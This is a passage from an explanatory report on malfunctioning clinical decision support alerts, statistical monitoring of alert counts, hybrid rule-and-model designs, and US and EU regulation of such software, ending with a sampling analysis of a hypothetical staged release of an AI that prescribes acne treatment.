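The researchers used the periods when the alert worked to estimate that it should have fired 33,293 times while the fault lasted. It fired 23,519 times, a shortfall of 29%. Since no alerts were lost in the first year, the shortfall after that must have been a little over 40%. The number of patients affected is smaller than the 9,774 missing alerts, because the alert can fire several times for one patient.

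### Too few alerts and too many

Wright and colleagues then examined the hospital's other alerts and found three more malfunctions.

| Alert | Cause | Difference from expected firings | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | Drug code changed | 9,774 too few | 39 months |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Stray conditions added to the rule | 176,708 too few | 850 days |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days |
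| Antiplatelet drug for heart disease | Drug classification service failed | 69,592 too many | 19 days |

Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking to the lead rule, apparently by accident, without entering any values, so no child could meet them. The hospital's log of rule changes didn't record the change, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. After the upgrade, the software suggested mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy.

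Users reported both surges of false alerts almost immediately. The researchers found the two cases of missing alerts themselves, one by luck and one from a graph. In a survey not designed to be representative, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers had experienced malfunctions, and 24 had learned of some from users. A hospital that relies on user reports will probably miss most cases in which an alert fails to fire.

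*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 US sites. The most common causes were mistakes in building a correctly designed rule (14 cases), mistakes in the design itself (11), new codes or terms that nobody had added to the rule (10) and defects in the record software (10). Rules fired when they should not have in 33 cases and failed to fire in 18. The count of rules that failed to fire is probably too low, because users reported 37 of the 68 cases and seldom notice a missing alert.

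*Improving Distributed Health Information Technology Integration through Enriched Context* (Thayer, 2024) includes a review by Thayer and colleagues that collected 130 malfunctions from 28 articles and added organisational policy, hardware errors and data sources to the list of causes. Only 29 of the 130 reports described how the fault might have affected patients, so we know much less about the resulting harm than about how rules break.

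Newer work shows similar problems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions involving the way patients take a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which the drug does not reach the whole body. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in a single blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease.

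### A lost code in each of the five arrangements

The thyroid alert was a rule with no learned model, so anyone who counted how often it fired could have found the fault. That check may not be possible in a hybrid, where the rule does not always produce separate alerts to count.

With *rules inside the model*, a lost code affects the network's inputs. The heart attack unit described at the start outputs 0.88 when troponin is above the limit and the ECG shows a new change. Suppose the laboratory gives its troponin test a new code, and the software treats the missing result as "not above the limit". The output falls to 0.12, which looks like any other low-risk output.

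The same happens with *rules before the model*. Suppose "takes amiodarone" adds 1.2 to a patient's score in a logistic regression, and the score without it is −2. The patient's risk should be 31%, but if the rule misses the new drug code, the model gives 12%. Staff have no reason to question that number because it is plausible.

With *rules in training*, the fault has no effect until the developer retrains the model. If 400 of 1,000 patients on the drug have the new code, the program applies the rule to only the other 600. The new model may follow the rule less closely, and no error message appears. Developers can guard against this by recording how many training cases each rule covers and comparing that number with the one from the previous run.

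When the *model comes before the rules*, the rule engine produces the final output, so it is possible to count how often its rules fire. But a new version of the model can stop a rule from firing, just as a new drug code can. If the old version extracted "amiodarone" from the notes and the new one extracts the brand name "Cordarone", a rule that requires an exact match for "amiodarone" will no longer fire.

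A system with *rules and model in parallel* gives the hospital two sets of answers to compare. The table below shows what happens if the rules stop flagging anyone, using the example from the ADHD section, with 1,000 patients and independent errors.

| | Rules working | Rules not firing |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 90 | 0 |
| Only the rules flag | 80 | 0 |
| Only the model flags | 180 | 270 |
| Neither flags | 650 | 730 |
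| Total disagreements | 260 | 270 |

The total number of disagreements hardly changes, so a hospital that counted only its referrals would probably not notice the fault, even though the number of ill patients whom neither part flags would rise from 2 to 10. Counting the two kinds of disagreement separately would make the fault obvious, because the number of patients flagged only by the rules would fall from 80 to zero.

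### One faulty feed for both parts

Comparing the two parts does not help if both receive the same wrong data. The antiplatelet alert at Brigham and Women's suggested an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. It identified these drugs through a separate classification service. After a server restart, a database fault caused the service to classify no drugs as antiplatelets. The alert then fired for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already on aspirin. Nearly three-quarters of its 94,343 firings during the fault were excess.

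A learned model that used the same service would also have classified these patients as untreated. The rules and the model would have agreed, and a parallel system would have recommended a second antiplatelet drug without referring anyone. When the rules and the model share a data feed, their errors can stop being independent for every patient at once. Thayer warns that splitting decision support into programs that communicate over a network, as in many hybrids, multiplies the ways it can fail.

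Separate data sources help here too. The rules could use the doctor's medication list, for example, and the model could use the pharmacy's dispensing records. Another safeguard is to run artificial patients through the whole system every day and check that the expected alerts appear. Wright's demonstration was in effect such a test. The artificial patients need fresh records, though, because a record created before November 2009 would have kept code 40, and the thyroid alert would have passed the test every day while failing for real patients.

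### When the guideline changes

Suppose a new guideline calls for a thyroid test every six months instead of every twelve. If the rules are in a separate engine, an analyst changes one number and then tests the edited rule and all the others. Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than the rule's author do the testing, in the system clinicians actually use.

The same edit can make a learned model inaccurate if the rule supplies its inputs. Suppose a hospital lowers its troponin limit. Before the change, 100 patients were above the limit, and 40% of them had a heart attack. The new limit adds 100 more patients, of whom 10% had one. The risk among patients marked "above limit" is now 25%, but the model's weight still reflects 40%. The developer has to refit the model, even though the edit to the rule was trivial.

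Changing a rule that acts inside the model or during training also requires retraining the model and validating it again. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 patients with the disease. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital needs nearly 7,000 records. After a change in treatment, collecting that many may take months.

In a parallel system, the hospital can edit the rules immediately and keep the old model for a while. The rules and the model will then disagree more often, because the model learned from patients treated under the old guideline, so staff should plan for more referrals. Retraining more often does not always help. Too much retraining can make a model unstable, while too little lets its performance decline, according to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025).

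### How far a count must fall

Suppose an alert normally fires 40 times a day. If the firings are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here √40 = 6.3. A day with 15 firings is then

(40 − 15) / 6.3 ≈ 4 standard deviations low

Chance alone would produce a count that low about once in 180,000 days, so someone should investigate the same day.

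Real counts vary more than this because fewer alerts fire at weekends and one patient can trigger several. If ten patients a day, on average, each trigger four alerts, the average count is still 40, but the standard deviation is 4 × √10 = 12.6, and a count of 15 is only two standard deviations low. A hospital should therefore estimate normal variation from each alert's own history, with separate figures for weekdays and weekends.

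A slow decline like that of the thyroid alert is harder to detect. Suppose the monthly count falls by 2% a month, starting from 1,200. The first month's drop is 24, which is less than the standard deviation of 35. A program that compares each month only with the previous one would probably never raise an alarm, although the alert would be firing 42% less often after 27 months. If the program instead compares each month with a fixed period when the rule was known to work, the fall exceeds three standard deviations in the fifth month.

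The choice of detection method matters in practice too. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tried six methods on alerts with known faults. Five detected the faults in the lead alert and in a pneumococcal vaccination alert. The researchers credit only the sixth, E-Divisive with Median, with detecting the fault in the thyroid alert.

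Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, searched five years of firings from 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. An expert looked at graphs of every alert and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. Four were confirmed malfunctions that staff had not noticed before, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained. The researchers also used control charts, which mark counts outside set limits and long runs on one side of the average. The charts were suitable for 154 of the alerts and had a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%.

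These two figures measure how closely the charts agreed with the expert's visual judgment, not how well they found malfunctions. The charts flagged 62 alerts, including 18 of the expert's 21, and only three of those 18 were confirmed malfunctions. The charts missed a fourth, a flu vaccination alert that nobody had switched back on for the season, which the expert found because its usual winter peak was missing.

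A hospital that monitors many alerts will inevitably get false alarms. If it checks 200 alerts every day and investigates any whose count is more than three standard deviations from the average, chance alone will produce nearly 200 investigations a year. Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with that many alerts has one or two real malfunctions a year. Weekly checks would cut the false alarms to about 28 a year, but a broken alert could go unnoticed for several more days.

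Counting alerts also cannot find a rule that never worked, because there is no normal period to compare against. In the larger collection, 37 of the 68 malfunctions were of this kind. Finding these faults requires testing the rule before and just after it goes into use, and reviewing individual patients' records.

### What a hospital should track

| Measure | Example | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
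| Firing rate | Alerts per day for each rule | Lost codes, disabled rules, faulty upgrades |
| Overrides | Share of alerts dismissed, with the reasons | Alerts for the wrong patients |
| Disagreement | Patients flagged only by the rules and only by the model | A fault in one part |
| Missing inputs | Share of patients without a troponin result | Broken feeds, renamed tests |
| Outcomes | Share of amiodarone patients with a recent TSH test | Faults that leave the other figures normal |

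The reasons clinicians type when they dismiss an alert are especially useful. One hospital's alert suggested insulin for emergency patients, and clinicians kept replying that the patient had already received it. Those replies led a researcher to an error in the rule. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also recommends monitoring IT support requests and processing times, and holding extra reviews after incidents or system updates.

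Outcomes are the most important measure, but they often arrive late. A report on outcomes can also have the same fault that the hospital is looking for. If an analyst had counted amiodarone patients by code 40, the report would have left out the patients the alert missed. A search by drug name or pharmacy records would have included them.

For the learned part, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for separate tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. For example, a hospital may start to see older patients without any loss of accuracy, in which case retraining would be unnecessary. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

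### A learned model that hides alerts

Rules that work as designed can also cause problems by firing too often. At a large New York health system, the number of alerts that interrupt clinicians grew from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. In December 2018, clinicians there ordered the shingles vaccine after only 6.4% of the alerts recommending it.

Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, trained a model to hide the alerts that clinicians were most likely to ignore. The existing rule still selected the patients who were due a vaccine. A boosted-tree model then used facts such as the clinician's specialty and past responses to estimate the chance that the clinician would respond. Another rule hid the alert if this score was below a cut-off, which the program reset every day with the aim of hiding half the alerts.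 In past data, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 alerts in the lower-scoring half.

The researchers switched the model on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks.

| Weekly average | Model off | Model on |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Alerts with a response | 1,162 | 1,118 |
| Vaccine orders | 331 | 326 |
| Alerts per order | 18.5 | 10.9 |

With the model on, clinicians saw 42% fewer alerts and ordered almost as many vaccines. Neither the small fall in orders nor the fall in responses was statistically significant. But the test covered only three weeks with the model on and three with it off, and weekly orders varied considerably while it was on. By a rough calculation, the results are also compatible with a drop of 40 orders a week, or 12%.

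The model predicts how clinicians will respond to an alert, not which patients would benefit. Like CONCERN's inputs, its training data depend on staff behaviour. Individual clinicians responded to between 0% and 92% of the shingles alerts, and their past responses had the most influence on the model. Patients whose doctor ignores every alert would therefore lose most of their reminders, however much they needed the vaccine. That may be acceptable for a vaccine reminder, which can wait until the next visit, but not for a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

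Hiding alerts also leaves the hospital without data on whether clinicians would have responded to them. The hospital could collect some by showing a random 5% of the alerts that the model would otherwise hide.

Suppression also makes the underlying rule harder to monitor. The model is supposed to reduce alerts from 6,124 a week to 3,541, but a lost vaccine code could cause the same drop. The hospital therefore needs to count how often the rule fires before the model suppresses any alerts.

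## United States and European law on rule-based and learned decision support

Under US device law, whether a developer must satisfy a regulator before selling decision support depends mainly on who uses the software, what data it analyses and how quickly the user has to act. In Europe, it depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do and, under the AI Act, on whether people wrote all the software's rules.

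### Four criteria for escaping US device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took decision support out of the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads them. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria are law. To be exempt, the software must

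1. not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from a measuring system such as an ECG;
2. work with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines;
3. support or give recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient;
4. let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and depending on its risk, the developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

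The criteria do not mention expert rules or learned models. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built and validated it, and which of a patient's data were missing. It does not ask for the model's weights to be readable. One example in the guidance is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, gives no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, and does not show which variables influenced the advice. The developer could probably correct all three without retraining the model.

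At the FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, agency official Aneesh Deoras said that software using a language model may also meet the fourth criterion if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis of its recommendations.

### The same software with less time

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It cites automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion), which grows under time pressure. Several examples in the guidance come in pairs that differ mainly in urgency.

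| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

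Under the guidance, software that combines ECG findings from a report with cardiac enzyme results from the record to identify a possible heart attack is a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. The cardiologists' rule for the 61-year-old woman with chest pain is therefore regulated, even though it has only two conditions and any doctor can read it. A learned model of long-term risk, however, may not face enforcement.

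Twenty-four hours is not a fixed limit. Deoras said that some predictions of harm within that time can still meet the fourth criterion, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. It is therefore unclear whether a system like CONCERN, which counts nurses' entries, is a device. The guidance treats software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of deterioration as a device, partly because repeated readings form a pattern. CONCERN ignores the readings' values and sounds no alarm. But its red circle may call for quick action, and the FDA might question whether a count of comments is medical information whose relevance doctors generally accept.

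### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Under the previous guidance, time-critical software failed both the third and fourth criteria (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022, *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*). The revision of 6 January 2026 made urgency relevant only to the fourth criterion, and the version of 29 January removed a leftover reference to urgency from the third. For emergency software, this changes the legal reasoning but seldom the result, since failing one criterion is enough.

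The FDA's treatment of single answers changed more. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022), a law firm's analysis, noted that a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion because the FDA considered it a specific output rather than a recommendation. Such a score still fails, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Deoras confirmed that this covers a single risk score when one is clinically appropriate.

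This probably helps learned models more than rules. A typical learned model returns one number, whereas rules taken from a guideline can easily produce a list of options, which was already acceptable in 2022. The protection is weaker than an exemption because the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcement without a change to the statute.

### Evidence-based and predictive tools in US health records

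A second set of federal rules applies to electronic health record software that developers submit for government certification. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The certification rules do distinguish expert rules from learned models. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition of a predictive tool, which covers algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" and then produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. If experts wrote a reminder from a guideline, the rules classify it as an evidence-based tool instead.

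Under this wording, a score's readability does not determine its category. A doctor can add up both the original SOFA score for organ failure and the updated version described earlier by hand. The original would count as evidence-based because experts set its thresholds, while the updated version would count as predictive because a program learned its points from patients' records.

The category determines how much the developer must disclose. For evidence-based tools, HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists items such as the source, the developer, the funder, the release date and any use of demographic or social data. Predictive tools need 31 items, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These items, often called a "model card", include the intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and plans for monitoring.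 Developers must also manage the risks of their predictive tools. The requirements took effect in January 2025.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has decided to abolish the model card. Its proposal, which ONC summarised in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule still abolishes the model card.

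The cut had not taken effect by 5 December 2026. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog, the rule takes effect on 28 December, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027. In its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, ONC planned the decision support change for the earlier date.

After that, developers will still have a reason to describe a model's data and validation, because software without such a description may fail the FDA's fourth criterion and lose its exemption. This does not replace the model card, because the FDA's recommendations are for deciding which software is exempt, and a tool that is a device anyway gains nothing from meeting the fourth criterion. A hospital that wants the 31 items for a sepsis alert may have to write them into its contract.

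### Europe classifies by possible harm

European device law has no equivalent of the four criteria. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment of disease, but not if it only stores or transmits records. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, in a case brought by the French industry association Snitem, that a program that uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a device. The FDA lists alerts of the same kind, such as a warning against certain beta-blockers in asthma, among its examples of exempt software, so the same expert rule can need a device assessment in the EU but not in the United States.

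Rule 11 of the Regulation sets the risk class of software that informs diagnosis or treatment:

| Worst likely result of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm | III |
| Serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

A notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess devices in all three classes before sale. Software for monitoring bodily processes has its own classes under Rule 11, and other software falls into class I, where manufacturers can usually certify their own products. The rule classifies software by its purpose and possible harm, so an ESI decision tree and a neural network for the same triage task should be in the same class.

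### When the AI Act applies to rules

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Decision support is high-risk if it is a medical device, or the safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. Most learned systems meet this condition because Rule 11 puts most decision support in class IIa or above. Decision support can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes triaging emergency patients.

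Both ways apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems that automatically carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons". An alert that uses such a rule to suggest a thyroid test after a year on amiodarone should therefore fall outside the Act.

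A more elaborate set of human-written rules may count as AI under the EU's AI Act. Recital 12 of the Act includes logic- and knowledge-based methods that infer from knowledge people have encoded. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission cited early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example, because they draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms using knowledge supplied by doctors. It is hard to say where following a rule ends and inference begins. Applying a single threshold is rule-following, while an engine that chains hundreds of rules into a diagnosis is probably making inferences. Neither the recital nor the guidelines bind a court.

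The exclusion would not seem to cover the Korean heart failure system. Only a rule engine runs when a patient arrives, but a learned decision tree supplied some of the paths, so people did not define all the rules. The same applies to rules drafted by a language model, unless doctors who review every rule count as having defined them, which the Act does not address.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. A learned triage tool can belong to both groups, and its developer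 should then plan for the earlier date.

The amendment has been in force since 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It also softened a duty that already applied to hospitals, which must now take measures to support staff's understanding of the AI they use but no longer have to ensure it. The amendment allows the Commission to waive particular AI Act requirements for products whose own legislation gives equal protection. Device law applies in the meantime, so a learned triage tool still needs its notified body assessment.

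### Three designs under four sets of rules

The table applies these laws to a yearly thyroid-test reminder, a model that suggests diabetes drugs to a doctor unless a rule vetoes them, and a language model that reads emergency notes so that a rule engine can flag heart attacks. The entries are interpretations of the texts above, not rulings by a regulator.

| | Rules alone | Model with rule veto | Language model and rule engine |
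|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis | Exempt or not enforced if the doctor can review the basis | Device |
| US record certification | Evidence-based | Predictive | Predictive |
| EU device law | Probably class IIa | Class IIa or higher | Class IIb or III |
| EU AI Act | Not AI | High-risk from August 2028 | High-risk, from December 2027 if used for triage |

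Adding a veto to a learned model does not change its category in any row of the table, even if the veto blocks 99% of dangerous suggestions. The model is still a predictive tool for US certification and still AI under the EU AI Act, because both definitions depend on the learned part.

A veto can still make compliance easier. The FDA recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline. If the veto removes metformin from the list, the screen can show that the patient's kidney function is 25 and the limit is 30. A doctor can check that in seconds, whereas a change in a model's score is harder to check. The developer still has to explain how the model ranked the remaining drugs.

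Some rules change the legal position by limiting the software's purpose. A developer could block a back-pain model from advising on anyone with a recent injury and sell it only for chronic pain. That purpose would then match one of the FDA's examples of unregulated software. Omitting the word "urgent" from the label would not be enough if the software still advised on emergencies.

Rules help less in the emergency design. The rule engine can display the troponin result, the quotation from the note and the points for each item, but a clear explanation does not give the clinician more time. The same architecture could escape enforcement if it processed clinic notes to estimate long-term risk. But if a neural network also analyzed the ECG trace, the software would fail the first criterion, even if the decision were not urgent and rules were applied to the network's output.

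The FDA has no separate guidance on generative AI yet. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risk of generative AI devices and monitor them after release. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's paper proposes two scales, the first for how independently a device acts and the second for how much harm a wrong output could do. A rule engine that can refuse a model's proposal might count in the developer's favour on the first scale, although it does not under the four criteria.

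In Europe, a learned model can be high-risk AI even if it only checks the recommendations of human-written rules. Suppose a rule engine recommends doses and a learned model blocks dangerous ones. The amended AI Act treats preventing risks to health as a safety function, so the model would probably be a safety component. If the dosing software must be assessed by a notified body, the model would then be high-risk AI. A rule that did the same job might fall outside the Act.

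### Staged release and what sampling can miss

Under these laws, much of the scrutiny happens before a system is released. A regulator could instead allow a system to be released in stages and loosen supervision as it treats more patients. For example, a US state could let an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical ones.

In this hypothetical scheme, a physician supervises the system in three stages:

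| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

The short list is an expert rule that limits the model's output. It excludes the drugs that could do the most damage, such as acne tablets with serious side effects, but it does not ensure that the model chooses well among the rest.

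State approval would not settle how federal device law applies to the system. A state can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but the FDA exemption covers only advice to a professional who can review it. From the 101st patient on, the patient gets the prescription before any physician sees it, so the later stages could hardly qualify for that exemption.

The first stage protects its patients well, but it tells the state little about how often the system makes a harmful decision. If 1 decision in 200 is harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 reviewed cases contain none is

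0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

A system five times safer, with 1 harmful decision in 1,000, would complete the first stage without a harmful decision 90% of the time. That is only about 1.5 times as often as the less safe system, so a clean first stage is weak evidence for loosening supervision.

All 500 cases together are more informative, because at a rate of 1 harmful decision in 200, the chance of no harmful decision falls to 8%. The physician would need to review about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This assumes that the physician recognises every harmful decision. With a 70% chance of recognising each one, the physician would find none in the first 100 cases 70% of the time, and none in all 500 cases 17% of the time. The second stage also finds errors only after patients have received the prescriptions. At the same rate, its 400 patients would receive two harmful prescriptions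 on average.

Weekly sampling finds harmful decisions even more slowly. Suppose the system treats 200 patients a week, one decision a week is harmful on average, and a physician checks 20 patients at random. Then 90% of the weekly samples would contain no harmful decision, and the physician would find the first one after about ten weeks on average. By then, around ten patients would have received a harmful prescription.

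Choosing the sample by risk can shorten this delay. Doctors advise against retinoids, a common group of acne drugs, during pregnancy. Suppose 2% of the patients are pregnant and the system wrongly prescribes a retinoid to a quarter of them. That alone makes 1 decision in 200 harmful. A physician who reviews 20 random decisions would miss the problem 90% of the time, but one who reviews decisions for 20 pregnant patients would miss it only 0.3% of the time. Once the physician finds the pattern, a rule can block retinoids unless the patient has confirmed that she is not pregnant.

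Results from 500 patients also provide little evidence about a version of the model that none of them used. If the developer replaced the model after patient 500 and the physician still checked only a weekly sample, any new errors would occur under the weakest supervision. A safer scheme would return to prior approval after a major update and have a physician check the new version on stored cases before it treats anyone.
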